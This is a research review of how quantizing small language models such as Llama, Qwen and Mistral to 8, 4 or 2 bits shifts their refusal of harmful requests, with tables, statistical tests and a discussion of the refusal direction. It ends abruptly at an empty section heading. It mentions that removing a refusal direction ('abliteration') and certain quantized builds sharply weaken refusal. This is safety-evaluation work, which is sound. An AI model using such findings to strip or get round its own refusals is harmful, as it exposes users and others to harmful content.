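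Five linguists labelled the replies of four versions of Llama-3.1-8B. One was a 4-bit build made with QUIK, which rounds most weights evenly but leaves the most important ones unrounded. Another was a 2-bit build made with QuIP#. A third, the "abliterated" version, was a 16-bit model with its refusal direction removed, as in the work of Arditi and colleagues.

| Version | Safe | Unsafe | Ambiguous | Error |
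|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 90.59% | 7.36% | 1.34% | 0.69% |
| 4-bit QUIK | 90.75% | 7.77% | 0.93% | 0.52% |
| 2-bit QuIP# | 78.81% | 13.45% | 1.44% | 6.28% |
| Abliterated | 58.67% | 37.03% | 2.75% | 1.53% |

The 4-bit build gave about four more unsafe replies than the original across the test, and the 2-bit build gave about 65 more. Unlike the keyword results, this is direct evidence that a 2-bit model can produce more harmful content as well as more broken text. The 2-bit increase was moderate, though, at 6 percentage points, compared with nearly 30 from removing the refusal direction. A safe reply also isn't necessarily a refusal, since a model can answer a provocative question harmlessly.

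Taken alone, the human labels fit the threshold view very well. The trouble is that the 4-bit and 2-bit builds also used different methods, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the method from that of the bit width. For a wider set of builds, Kharinaev and colleagues turned to a language-model judge, Gemma 2 27B, which agreed with the linguists 92% of the time. These are its figures for the share of safe replies on OpenSafetyMini:

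| Build | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 93.06% | 84.82% |
| 4-bit QUIK | 93.25% | 76.38% |
| 4-bit AWQ | 89.50% | 83.13% |
| 4-bit QuIP# | 84.44% | 79.48% |
| 2-bit AQLM | 89.03% | 77.88% |
| 2-bit QuIP# | 84.25% | 70.10% |

QuIP# is the only method here with both a 4-bit and a 2-bit build. On Llama, its share of safe replies was already down by 8.6 points at 4 bits, and it fell only another 0.2 at 2 bits. So the difference between the 4-bit and 2-bit builds in the human labels may come more from the change from QUIK to QuIP# than from the lower bit width. On Mistral, though, going from 4 to 2 bits lowered the share by 9.4 points, and on the original XSafety questions it fell by 4.2 points for Llama and 6.8 for Mistral.

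The results for AQLM are stronger evidence against a fixed breaking point. On Llama, 2-bit AQLM gave 89.0% safe replies, compared with 89.5% for 4-bit AWQ and 84.4% for 4-bit QuIP#. On Mistral, it did slightly better than 4-bit QUIK. Its learned codebooks may be why it loses less at 2 bits. The 2-bit AQLM model in the study by Chen and colleagues was far less safe, but it came from an older model and had been fine-tuned.

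Quantizing to 4 bits didn't reliably preserve refusal in Mistral either. Its three 4-bit builds lost between 1.7 and 8.4 points, and QUIK, the method that did best on Llama, did worst on Mistral. Still, the average loss was larger at 2 bits for both models, rising from 4.0 points at 4 bits to 6.4 at 2 bits for Llama, and from 5.2 to 10.8 for Mistral. Those averages mix different methods and rest on two or three builds each, so they support only a general tendency.

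### Where the break falls

These studies find the break at different bit widths. Hong and colleagues found severe damage in a 3-bit GPTQ build, while most of Kadadekar's models lost little at Q3_K_S but had problems at Q2_K. Part of this disagreement may come from the labels, since Q2_K takes 3.16 bits per weight on Llama-3.1-8B, and a plain 3-bit build that stores a 16-bit scale and a 16-bit offset for every 128 weights takes 3.25. A "3-bit" GPTQ model and a "2-bit" k-quant can therefore be almost the same size, and both results would put the break a little above 3 actual bits per weight. This doesn't explain the AQLM results, because AQLM's 2-bit builds do use about 2 bits per weight.

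*Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) gives a clearer example of a break, though it tests rounding the cache of information about earlier text rather than the weights. Of 320 harmful requests from HarmBench, another standard collection, Gemma-2-9B refused 72.8% with an unrounded cache, 73.1% at 4 bits, 71.6% at 3 bits and 13.4% at 2 bits.

Even there, the pattern varied between models. DeepSeek-7B had already dropped from 51.9% to 32.8% at 3 bits, while Llama-3.1-8B rose from 65.3% to 76.6% at 3 bits before falling to 34.7% at 2. All three held within about two points at 4 bits. Cache errors and weight errors affect a model differently, so these figures can't be used to predict the bit width at which refusal would break under weight quantization. But they show that refusal can drop suddenly, and that the bit width where it does can depend on the model even when the kind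 of quantization stays the same.

Later work has also qualified Hong and colleagues' claim about 4 bits. Their finding that no score dropped by more than 5 points came from one model and two methods, and it did not show whether refusal itself would hold in other models. Kaya found that a 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B was less compliant than the original, while 4-bit copies of two Qwen models were slightly more compliant. Kadadekar's results for AWQ and GPTQ are harder to reconcile with a safe 4-bit level. Seven of the eleven builds, all 4-bit, lost between 12 and 68 points of direct refusal although their text quality held up.

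## The view that the particular build matters more than the bit count

Two 4-bit builds of the same model can refuse at very different rates. On this view, the method, the tool, its settings and the sample text together determine each weight's new value, and the bit width only limits how far that value can be from the original. Most of the evidence comes from two 2026 studies. One compared eleven AWQ and GPTQ builds with k-quants of the same models, and the other changed the pattern of the rounding error but not its size.

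### Eleven builds at 4 bits

Kadadekar made AWQ and GPTQ builds of the six models from the GGUF ladder. The AWQ tool couldn't handle Phi-2's architecture, which left eleven builds. Under the keyword rule, all eleven had refusal rates 12 to 68 percentage points below their baselines. In seven of them, text quality improved or stayed within two points of the baseline, so they would have passed a quality check.

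The table shows Banterhearts' figures for how many percentage points refusal fell in the four smaller models. Each cell gives the keyword figure and then the judge's figure, and a minus sign means refusal rose.

| Model | Q4_K_M | AWQ | GPTQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 3.2 / 0.5 | 61.8 / 37.4 | 68.2 / 44.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 10.0 / 0.0 | 22.7 / 22.7 | 20.9 / 21.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 4.1 / 1.3 | 24.5 / 16.4 | 47.7 / 29.5 |
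| Phi-2 | 3.6 / −2.7 | no build | 55.5 / 28.1 |

Storage size can't explain the difference in refusal. A 4-bit build with groups of 128 weights uses about 4.25 bits per weight, roughly one bit more than Q2_K, yet all seven AWQ and GPTQ builds in the table had lower judged refusal than the Q2_K build of the same model.

Some of the losses were on plainly harmful requests. On what appear to be the AdvBench prompts alone, keyword refusal fell by 90 points for Phi-2's GPTQ build, 59 for Llama-3.2-1B's and 52 for Qwen2.5-1.5B's, and all three drops would count as collapses.

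The judge figures for the two Llama models are less reliable, because Gemma labelled the AWQ and GPTQ replies but probably not the baseline replies. It labelled both for Qwen2.5-1.5B and Phi-2, where judged refusal fell by 16 to 30 points. Under the keyword rule, Mistral-7B's refusal rate fell by 15.9 points with AWQ and 12.3 with GPTQ, but these drops are also hard to interpret because the rule misses most of that model's refusals.

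### A change of software

A larger problem with the comparison is that the baselines and the k-quants ran in Ollama, a program built on llama.cpp, while the AWQ and GPTQ builds ran in Transformers, a Python library. Any effect of switching software therefore counts as a loss from quantization.

Banterhearts' *Technical Report 136* (2026) compares Ollama with vLLM and TGI, two server programs that load model files in the same format as Transformers. In vLLM and TGI, the unquantized Llama-3.2-1B refused 54% of AdvBench requests and 50% of jailbreaks. In Ollama, its 4-bit and 8-bit copies refused 88% to 95% of the AdvBench requests and 92.5% to 98.3% of the jailbreaks. Rounding can't explain why the unquantized model refused so much less often than its own quantized copies.

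These results allow a rough correction of the baseline. Refusal rates of 54% on 100 AdvBench requests and 50% on 120 jailbreaks give 114 refusals out of 220, or 51.8%. The AWQ build of Llama-3.2-1B refused 31.8% and the GPTQ build 25.5%, so they lost about 20 and 26 points from this baseline, rather than 62 and 68. The correction assumes that Transformers behaves like the two server programs, which nobody has tested for this model.

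Banterhearts identifies the chat template as a likely but unproven cause of the difference in refusal. The template is the set of markers that wraps a user's message before the model reads it. A GGUF file carries its own copy, while the other programs build theirs from a separate configuration file, so the two versions may differ in ways that affect refusal.

The quality scores also suggest that something other than rounding changed. In both Llama-3.2-1B builds, BERTScore, which measures how closely a model's text matches a reference answer, rose by more than eight points, and ROUGE-L, which counts shared wording, rose by more than 25. Rounding a model's weights shouldn't improve its writing that much. Banterhearts attributes the gains to the models writing long answers to harmful requests instead of short refusals, but the quality tests Kadadekar lists are ordinary tasks such as summarization,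 question answering and code. A change in how the software presents the prompts is a better explanation. Banterhearts' *Technical Report 125 v3* calls the Llama scores "inflated", so the finding that text quality held up is weak evidence for those builds.

One retest did keep the software constant. FriendliAI's *Quantization Details*, a copy of Kadadekar's notes on the AWQ build of Qwen2.5-1.5B, describes an August 2026 test of the build and its original, both run in Transformers. The build refused all 12 harmful requests that the original refused. If it had lost 18% of the original's refusals, as the earlier judge figures imply, it would still refuse all 12 about 9% of the time, so the retest is evidence against a large loss but doesn't rule one out. The same notes report a judged refusal rate of 91% for the build on AdvBench. It therefore can't have lost more than nine points there, and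 most of its judged loss must have been on jailbreaks.

Comparing AWQ with GPTQ avoids the problem, because both ran in Transformers. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, the AWQ build refused 59.5% of the prompts under the keyword rule and the GPTQ build refused 36.4%. Under the judge, the rates were 75.5% and 62.3%. Both builds had the same nominal bit width, group size and judge, so this gap is better evidence that the build matters than the much larger gap between GPTQ and Q4_K_M. However, the AWQ and GPTQ builds of Llama-3.2-3B were within two points of each other.

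### Same size of error, different pattern

If two 4-bit builds behave differently, the cause could be the size of the rounding error or its pattern across the weights. To distinguish these causes, Kaya constructed artificial errors of the same size as the real one.

The experiment began with two models whose refusal had shifted after plain rounding to 4 bits in groups of 64. In a test that supplies the start of the reply, the 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B produced harmful content 6.2 percentage points more often than the original. On 400 jailbreaks from WildJailbreak, the 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B complied 10.3 points less often than the original (34.8% versus 45.0%). Neither 8-bit copy showed a significant shift.

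Kaya then took these steps for each model:

1. Subtract each original weight matrix *W* from its quantized version to get the rounding error *E*.
2. Add *E* to *W* in a 16-bit model. This should reproduce the quantized model's behaviour and serves as a check on the method.
3. Build the mirror, *W* − *E*. A weight that rounding moved from −0.043 to −0.048 goes to −0.038 instead.
4. Make three versions that shuffle the errors within each group of 64 weights, so that each group keeps the same error values but in different places.
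5. Make three versions with random errors drawn from a bell curve (Gaussian errors), scaled so that each row of the matrix has the same total error as before.
6. Build *W* + ½*E* and *W* + 2*E*, which keep the pattern and change the size.

The table gives the shift in harmful compliance for each version, in percentage points. Positive numbers mean less refusal.

| Version | Qwen2.5-3B, opening supplied | Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreaks |
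|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit build | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| *W* + *E* | +4.8 | −10.7 |
| *W* − *E* (mirror) | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled errors | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Gaussian errors | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
| *W* + ½*E* | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| *W* + 2*E* | +10.7 | −17.8 |

The six random errors averaged +0.4 points for Qwen and −1.1 for Llama, and neither average differed significantly from zero. The mirror reversed the sign of the estimated shift in both models. Neither mirror result was significant alone, but each differed clearly from the real build's result. From the mirror up to the doubled error, the shift changed almost linearly, with slopes of +4.6 points per unit of *E* for Qwen and −7.2 for Llama.

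A simple approximation accounts for most of this. For small errors, the shift should be roughly the sum, over all weights, of each weight's error multiplied by that weight's influence on the compliance rate:

shift ≈ *g*₁*e*₁ + *g*₂*e*₂ + … + *g*ₙ*e*ₙ

Here *e* is the error in a weight and *g* is the weight's influence. Reversing every error reverses the sum, and doubling every error doubles it. With random errors, the sum averages out to zero over many draws, though a single draw can land some way from zero. The fit isn't exact, because Llama's mirror raised compliance by 3.7 points while the real build lowered it by 10.3. The average of the two changes is −3.3 points, so up to a third of Llama's shift doesn't depend on the sign of the error.

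The size of an error therefore doesn't determine whether a model refuses more or less, but it does affect how far refusal moves. The rounding step roughly doubles from 4 bits to 3, and doubling *E* took Llama's shift from −10.3 to −17.8. A real 3-bit build would have a new error pattern, so its shift could go the other way, but larger errors allow larger shifts in either direction. The build view and the threshold view are compatible here, because builds could shift refusal in different directions at every bit width and still cause serious problems mainly at the low ones.

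Kaya calls both shifts specific to the rounding error, but six random errors per model are too few to show that rounding has an effect on refusal that random errors lack. The random errors moved Llama by anything from −7.3 to +6.5 points, so the real error might be one more draw from a wide distribution. In both models, the real error produced a larger shift than all six random errors, which would happen by chance one time in seven for each model. But Kaya chose these two models because their real builds had shifted, which makes extreme results more likely. The shuffled errors also lowered Llama's compliance by 4.8 points on average, about half of the real shift, so some of the effect may come from the error values in each group, regardless of where they fall within it.

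The labels are another weak point, because the results for the altered versions depend on one language-model judge, a 4-bit Qwen2.5-14B. For the real 4-bit Llama build, a second judge, Llama Guard, also found fewer unsafe replies on the jailbreaks, with a drop of 7.2 points. Human labels exist only for the test with a supplied opening, and Kaya was the only annotator. They confirmed the direction of Qwen's shift, but its size is less certain because they put it at 19.4 points (95% interval 6.0 to 33.4) instead of 6.2.

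### Other methods at the same bit width

Real quantization methods also produce different error patterns, and Kaya tried several on the same two models. The MLX versions of AWQ and GPTQ write the same 4.5-bit format as plain rounding. AWQ reproduced most of Qwen's shift (+4.8 points) but not Llama's (+1.0). GPTQ shifted Llama by −5.2 points, but its Qwen build was so badly damaged that Kaya excluded it. Q4_K_M had no significant effect on either model, although plain rounding in groups of 32, which also uses 5.0 bits per weight, shifted Qwen by +4.1 points.

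The resemblance between a build's error and that of a build already tested does not reliably predict the new build's effect on compliance. Kaya measured this resemblance as a cosine, which is 1 when two errors point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. On Llama, the typical cosine between GPTQ's error and the plain rounding error was 0.32. After adjusting for GPTQ's slightly larger error, this predicts a fall in compliance of about four points, close to the 5.2 observed. The error of MXFP4, a 4-bit floating-point format, had a cosine of 0.07 with plain rounding, which predicts a fall of about one point, but compliance fell by 16.0.

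A check of ordinary text prediction wouldn't have found these shifts either. The Llama model with half the rounding error lost only 0.005 nats per token in log-likelihood on the original model's harmless replies, but its rate of compliance with jailbreaks was 5.8 points lower. For Qwen, MXFP4 caused the largest loss of likelihood among the working builds but no significant shift in compliance.

### The conflict over Llama-3.2-3B

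Llama-3.2-3B is the only model that appears in both studies, and their results for it conflict on AWQ and GPTQ. Kadadekar found that its refusal rate fell 22.7 points with AWQ and 20.9 with GPTQ. Kaya found no significant change with AWQ and slightly less compliance with GPTQ. The studies agree about Q4_K_M when refusals are counted using the judge rather than the keyword rule. Kadadekar's judge scores showed no change, and Kaya's showed a small, non-significant rise in compliance.

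The builds differed. Kadadekar lists the tools as AutoAWQ and AutoGPTQ, with groups of 128 weights, while Kaya used MLX with groups of 64. Kadadekar's tools are in some doubt, because the notes that FriendliAI reproduces for the Qwen2.5-1.5B build list llmcompressor instead. Those notes also list 128 samples of Wikipedia text as the calibration data, which guides the rounding, while Kaya used 128 sequences from MLX's default text.

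Kaya's experiment suggests that such different builds would behave differently, but the difference would have to be large to explain a loss of more than 20 points of refusal. The largest rise in compliance among Kaya's altered versions of Llama was 6.5 points, with one of the Gaussian errors, which is less than a third of that loss. Larger groups increase the rounding error somewhat, but probably not enough to account for the rest.

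The prompts could explain more of the difference between the two studies' results. Kadadekar combined plain AdvBench requests with jailbreaks, and the judge scored baseline refusal at 100%, so refusal could only fall. Kaya used WildJailbreak prompts, and the original model complied with 45% of them, so refusal could rise or fall. Kaya didn't test the AWQ and GPTQ builds of Llama on plain requests, so those builds might refuse fewer of them than the original does. It would be odd, though, for a build to start answering many plain requests without also answering more disguised ones.

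The keyword rule can't fully explain the losses, since the judge's labels show losses of the same size. But if the baseline labels came from a more lenient judge than Gemma, the real loss is smaller than 22 points. Claude Sonnet 4 later relabelled a sample from every build, and Kadadekar reports that the ten builds flagged for losing refusal while keeping their quality all stayed in that category. This is limited reassurance, because the categories must still have rested largely on the keyword rule. One of the ten, Llama-3.2-1B at Q3_K_S, was flagged even though its judged refusal had fallen by only 3.6 points.

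The software is the most plausible single cause. For Llama-3.2-3B, Banterhearts found that the unquantized model scored about six points lower on safety in vLLM and TGI than its quantized copies did in Ollama. That score covers 468 prompts, including tests of bias and truthfulness. If the whole gap came from the 220 refusal prompts, the difference on those prompts would be about 13 points, more than half of the reported loss.

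Kaya avoided this problem by comparing each build with an original in the same program. The full-precision Llama's results also differed by only 0.8 points between MLX and llama.cpp. Kaya sent llama.cpp prompts already converted to token IDs, so the model received exactly the same input in both programs. That agreement fits the suspicion that chat templates, not the programs' arithmetic, caused the differences Banterhearts saw.

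Kaya's result therefore deserves more weight for this model, because it compares like with like. A fair repeat of Kadadekar's test would run the original Llama-3.2-3B in Transformers with the same template as the AWQ and GPTQ builds, and use Gemma to label all the replies. Without that repeat, the 20-point losses show that those builds refused less in Kadadekar's set-up, but not that AWQ and GPTQ caused the whole difference.

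### What happens to the refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues showed that removing a single direction from a model's activations can stop it from refusing. If quantization destroyed that direction, that would explain why some builds refuse less often, and checking the direction could replace testing the model's behaviour.

Banterhearts' *Technical Report 146* (2026) describes such a check on all eleven AWQ and GPTQ builds. The team used Arditi and colleagues' method, with 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, to find each build's refusal direction about 65% of the way through its layers, then compared it with that of the original model.

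The direction barely changed, with its cosine with the original between 0.980 and 0.999 and its length within 2.3%. For Llama-3.2-3B, the cosines were 0.991 with AWQ and 0.982 with GPTQ. Llama-3.2-1B's GPTQ build had the largest reported loss of refusal, at 68 points, and a cosine of 0.980. Mistral-7B's two builds had the highest cosines, 0.999 and 0.998, but still lost 16 and 12 points of keyword refusal.

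Kadadekar concludes that the cosine doesn't predict which builds fail. Cosines for the builds that lost refusal but kept their text quality did not differ significantly from those for the rest (*p* = 0.61). This was a weak test because the other AWQ and GPTQ builds had also lost refusal, by 14 to 48 points, and differed mainly in their quality scores. Across the eleven builds, a lower cosine went with a larger keyword loss (correlation about −0.5), but with so few builds the pattern could easily be chance, and the software problem affects the losses as well. The cosine couldn't be used as a pass mark, since the builds with the least change in direction still lost refusals.

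Kaya also measured how far each prompt's activations lay along the original refusal direction. A build can keep that direction intact while placing harmful prompts less far along it. The 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B moved prompts away from refusal, and its mirror moved them slightly towards it. But MXFP4 and one of the Gaussian errors moved prompts almost as far as the real build did without making the model significantly more compliant. For Llama, the movements were small and mostly in the expected direction, but the version with the doubled error moved prompts away from refusal and still complied the least. The correlation between movement and behaviour was −0.44 across 15 versions of Qwen and −0.54 across 14 versions of Llama, and only the Llama correlation was statistically significant.

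Both teams measured the direction without intervening on it, and neither tested a model above eight billion weights. Their results rule out the simple explanation that 4-bit quantization erases the refusal direction. The cause may be other directions, later layers that act on the signal, or small movements that matter only for borderline prompts.

Banterhearts also examined individual neurons. In all eleven builds, the neurons that responded most differently to harmful and harmless prompts had errors averaging 1.4 times those of the other neurons. Because every build showed this pattern, it couldn't identify the worst ones. The model's confidence in its first token was no more useful, because GPTQ usually raised it and AWQ had little effect on it, though builds made with either method reportedly refused less often.

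Kadadekar had more success with an index of how a model words its refusals, which rises when refusals get longer and their openings become more varied. The index flagged all ten builds that had lost refusal while keeping all or nearly all of their quality, and put 23 of the other 35 quantized builds in a low-risk group. Part of that success may be an artifact of the measurement. When only a few refusals remain, most of their openings will be unique, and the keyword rule tends to miss refusals with unusual openings. Kadadekar set the index's weights and cut-offs on these same builds, and advises recalibrating it before using it on others.

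## Whether 8-bit and 4-bit changes exceed measurement noise

Apart from the disputed AWQ and GPTQ failures, most reported changes at 8 and 4 bits are a few percentage points on a few hundred prompts. Changes that small can occur by chance even when quantization has no overall effect on refusal.

### Answers that change by accident

Kaya measured these accidents by comparing three models with their 8-bit copies on 562 harmful requests. The test supplied the opening of a compliant reply and used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next token. When Kaya reran two of the originals on 100 requests, they produced identical text, so any difference between an original and its copy had to come from the weights.

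The 8-bit copies predicted ordinary text almost exactly as well as the originals, but only 8% of Qwen2.5-3B's replies, 35% of Llama-3.2-3B's and 7% of Qwen3-4B's matched the original model's replies token for token. The next table gives the churn (the share of prompts whose label changed) and the shift in the rate of harmful replies, in percentage points.

| Model | 8-bit churn | 8-bit shift | 4-bit churn | 4-bit shift |
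|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 9.6% | +0.7 | 18.0% | +6.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 10.1% | −1.2 | 18.5% | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 3.0% | −1.2 | 8.0% | −1.6 |

None of the 8-bit shifts differed significantly from zero. At 4 bits, roughly twice as many prompts changed label, but only Qwen2.5-3B's rate shifted significantly. For Llama's 4-bit copy, 104 prompts changed label, 52 in each direction, so its overall rate stayed the same. Counting only the changes in one direction would make the model look either more harmful or safer after quantization.

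Random sampling causes about as much disagreement between runs as 4-bit rounding does. When Kaya sampled tokens from the original Llama instead of always taking the most likely one, two runs of the same weights disagreed on 18.9% of prompts. A run of the original disagreed with a run of the 4-bit copy on 19.4%. For Qwen2.5-3B, the figures were 15.1% and 18.1%.

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, found similar instability without quantization. Larsen gave 876 harmful requests to four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A language-model judge labelled each reply as refusing, partly complying or complying. At a temperature of 1.0, between 12.6% and 23.6% of prompts, depending on the model, got more than one label across the five runs. Comparing only two runs would give lower figures, because the label would have fewer chances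 to change.

Even under greedy decoding, 4.9% to 12.0% of prompts got mixed labels. Larsen ran the models in batches on a graphics processor, where small differences in the order of arithmetic can alter the output. Llama-3.1-8B gave five identical replies to 73.4% of prompts, but Qwen2.5-7B to only 17.6%. The judge was inconsistent too, giving mixed labels to nine of the 154 prompts for which Qwen2.5-7B's five replies were identical. Greedy decoding therefore doesn't guarantee a noise-free comparison, and a study run on such hardware needs to test the original model twice to measure how much its results vary between runs.

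Churn also varies with the topic of the request. For Llama-3.1-8B, Larsen called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 runs agreed. Of the 112 requests involving copyright, 89% were unstable, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm.

Unstable refusals still matter when a user can try repeatedly. In *Stochastic Monkeys at Play*, Vega, Huang and colleagues (2024) tried 25 randomly altered versions of each of 450 harmful prompts, with changes such as replacing a few characters. The success rate rose by up to 11 to 21 percentage points for models from the Llama 3, Phi 3 and Qwen 2 families. They also found that models with more aggressive weight quantization tended to be less safe. With 25 attempts per prompt, a build with less stable refusals can score worse even if its average refusal rate hasn't changed. In Kaya's sampled runs, the 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B had less stable labels than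 the original, but the 4-bit Llama did not.

### Testing a shift

A paired test uses only the prompts whose label differs between the original and the copy, and checks whether those changes go in one direction more often than the other. For the 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B, 461 of the 562 prompts kept their label. On 33 prompts only the original gave a harmful reply, and on 68 only the 4-bit copy did.

If rounding were equally likely to change a response in either direction, those 101 prompts would be expected to split 50.5 each way, with a standard deviation of √101/2, or about 5.0. A count of 68 is 3.5 standard deviations above the expected number. The exact version of this calculation, McNemar's test, gives a *p*-value of about 0.0006. Kaya tested three models and applied the Holm correction for multiple tests, which raised the *p*-value to 0.0019.

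Smaller shifts can be equally convincing if few labels change. Without a supplied opening, Qwen2.5-3B gave harmful replies to 1.6% of the same requests at full precision and 4.3% at 4 bits. Only 19 labels changed, and 17 of those changes were new harmful replies from the 4-bit copy. The uncorrected *p*-value for this 2.7-point shift was 0.0007, almost the same as for the 6.2-point shift.

An approximate 95% interval for a shift on *n* prompts is

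shift ± 1.96 × √((churn − shift²) / *n*)

with the shift and churn written as fractions. For the split of 33 to 68, this gives 6.2 ± 3.5 points, or about 2.8 to 9.7. An analysis that treated the two sets of replies as unrelated samples would give a wider margin of about 4.8 points, because it would ignore the fact that both models answered the same prompts.

The same formula gives these intervals around an observed change of 3 points:

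| Prompts | Interval at 10% churn | Interval at 18% churn |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −3.2 to +9.2 | −5.3 to +11.3 |
| 200 | −1.4 to +7.4 | −2.9 to +8.9 |
| 500 | +0.2 to +5.8 | −0.7 to +6.7 |

On 100 prompts, a 3-point change is a net difference of three replies and could easily be chance. Even with 500 prompts, the confidence interval for a 3-point change only just excludes zero at 10% churn. An 80% chance of detecting a true 3-point shift would require about 870 prompts at 10% churn and about 1,570 at 18%. Rewritten versions of one question don't count as fully separate prompts, because a model tends to respond to them similarly. Kaya therefore based the SORRY-Bench intervals on the benchmark's 120 underlying questions instead of on every rewrite.

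Kaya twice got misleading results from small samples. The first came from testing whether a 16-bit Qwen2.5-3B with the rounding error added behaves like the 4-bit copy. On the first 150 prompts the two versions shifted by 0.7 and 4.7 points, which suggested that they behaved differently, but on all 562 their shifts were only 1.4 points apart. The second came from a 4-bit Qwen3-4B that complied with jailbreaks 10.0 points more often than the original model on 200 prompts. On 400 new prompts the shift was 3.8 points and no longer significant after correction. Large early results often shrink like this because researchers are more likely to follow up shifts that are large partly by chance.

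### When a copy counts as equivalent

Suppose a study finds no net shift in refusal rate on 100 prompts with 18% churn. The 95% interval runs from about −8 to +8 percentage points, so the quantized model could still be noticeably less safe than the original. A report of "no significant change" would be accurate, but it wouldn't show that the two models refuse equally often.

To show that two models are equivalent, researchers choose an equivalence margin, the largest shift they are willing to treat as unimportant, and check that the whole 90% interval lies inside it. The level is usually 90% because the method combines two one-sided tests at 5% each, one for a shift that is too high and one for a shift that is too low. Kaya used a margin of 5 points in either direction. With a supplied opening, the intervals from the judge's labels were −3.0 to +3.0 points for the 4-bit Llama and −3.6 to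 +0.4 for the 4-bit Qwen3-4B, so both passed. Kaya's hand labels covered fewer replies and gave intervals of −9.1 to +10.7 for Llama and −10.8 to +0.3 for Qwen3-4B, which are too wide to establish equivalence.

The three 8-bit copies would also pass by the formula above, since none of their 90% intervals extends beyond 3.5 points. This is stronger evidence for 8 bits than the lack of a significant difference.

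Kadadekar did not run a formal equivalence test. The largest change in judged refusal at Q4_K_M was 2.73 points, or a net six of 220 prompts. A 90% interval around that change would stay within a five-point margin only if the judged outcome changed, in either direction, on fewer than about 4% of prompts. That may be true of models that refuse nearly everything, but the published rates are not enough to confirm it.

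A five-point margin is also wide when the original model almost never complies. The 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B would count as equivalent to the original, although it gave harmful replies nearly three times as often (4.3% versus 1.6%) and the difference was highly significant.

### The 8-bit and 4-bit shifts side by side

Three further studies cover both bit widths. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* compares five methods on three models. Its main refusal test runs Do-Not-Answer, a set of 939 instructions that a model should decline, with three random seeds. *Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) tests two Qwen3 models on SORRY-Bench. *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (Prasad and Pal, 2026) tests nine models at 16, 8 and 4 bits and at six temperatures, producing about 322,000 replies.

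The table below gives each shift in percentage points, with a plus sign for an increase in harmful replies. A dash marks a width with no comparable figure. The rows use different prompts and judges, so averaging them would be meaningless. The table omits the 8-bit losses that Chen and colleagues reported, mostly in fine-tuned copies. It also omits Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ builds, which ran in different software from the original models.

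| Source | Model | Prompts | Judge | 8-bit shift | 4-bit shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaya | Qwen2.5-3B | 562 requests, opening supplied | Qwen2.5-14B | MLX +0.7 | MLX +6.2 |
| Kaya | Llama-3.2-3B | Same | Same | MLX −1.2 | MLX 0.0 |
| Kaya | Qwen3-4B | Same | Same | MLX −1.2 | MLX −1.6 |
| Kaya | Llama-3.2-3B | 400 jailbreaks | Same | MLX −1.3, Q8_0 −2.8 | MLX −10.3, Q4_K_M +2.5 |
| Kadadekar | Four models at 8 bits, six at 4 | 220, plain and disguised | Gemma 3 12B | Q8_0, at most 2.6 either way | Q4_K_M, at most 2.7 either way |
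| *Critical Weight Protection* | Gemma-7B | 939 from Do-Not-Answer | Trained classifier | FP8 +2.3, LLM.int8() +2.2 | GPTQ +2.9, AWQ +2.6 |
| *Critical Weight Protection* | Llama-3.1-8B | Same | Same | FP8 +0.5, LLM.int8() −0.5, SmoothQuant +0.2 | GPTQ +0.6, AWQ −0.1 |
| *Critical Weight Protection* | Qwen2.5-7B | Same | Same | FP8 +0.3, LLM.int8() +0.1, SmoothQuant +0.4 | GPTQ +0.2, AWQ +0.4 |
| Agnihotri and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 300 from SORRY-Bench | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | INT8 −1.3 | AWQ −3.7, INT4 +4.3 |
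| Agnihotri and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 426 from SORRY-Bench | Fine-tuned Mistral-7B | – | INT4 +8.2 |
| Agnihotri and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B | 450 from SORRY-Bench | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | INT8 +3.1 | AWQ +3.6, INT4 +20.9 |
| Kharinaev and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 1,067 from OpenSafetyMini | Gemma 2 27B | – | QUIK −0.2, AWQ +3.6, QuIP# +8.6 |
| Kharinaev and colleagues | Mistral-7B | Same | Same | – | AWQ +1.7, QuIP# +5.3, QUIK +8.4 |
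| Prasad and Pal | SmolLM3-3B | About 2,000 replies per setting | Six language models | – | AWQ +17.5 |

### Reading the 8-bit results

The 8-bit shifts in the table are all about three points or smaller, and they go in both directions. Kaya's largest 8-bit shift was in the Q8_0 copy of Llama-3.2-3B, which complied with jailbreaks 2.8 points less often than the original. The *p*-value was 0.027 before correction and 0.11 after, and the MLX 8-bit copy showed no significant shift on the same prompts.

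FP8, LLM.int8() and SmoothQuant changed the Do-Not-Answer results for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B by no more than half a point. These methods round the activations as well as the weights, so they should disturb a model more than weight quantization alone.

The result for Gemma-7B is less clear. All four of its working copies gave harmful replies 2.2 to 2.9 points more often than the original, and 4-bit quantization was barely worse than 8-bit. This could be a small, real increase, but all four comparisons use the same measurement of the original. If that measurement happened to be low, every copy would look worse by a similar amount. On HEx-PHI, another set of harmful prompts, the four copies were within 0.7 points of the original.

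The SmoothQuant version of Gemma, which the table leaves out, had an attack success rate of 100% on both sets. The model had broken down and was producing irrelevant or invalid text. The classifiers counted this text as harmful, an error that no significance test would detect.

The 8-bit Qwen3-1.7B gave 14 more harmful replies than the original model on 450 prompts. This difference would be statistically significant only if at most 44 labels (just under 10%) changed between the two models. That is possible, but Agnihotri and colleagues reported rates but not how many labels changed.

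The 8-bit results make a large loss of refusal unlikely in ordinary copies of these models, but they can't rule out shifts of one or two points. The ten-point rise that Chen and colleagues found with 8-bit AWQ is still unexplained, and no other study in this group found a similar one.

### Reading the 4-bit results

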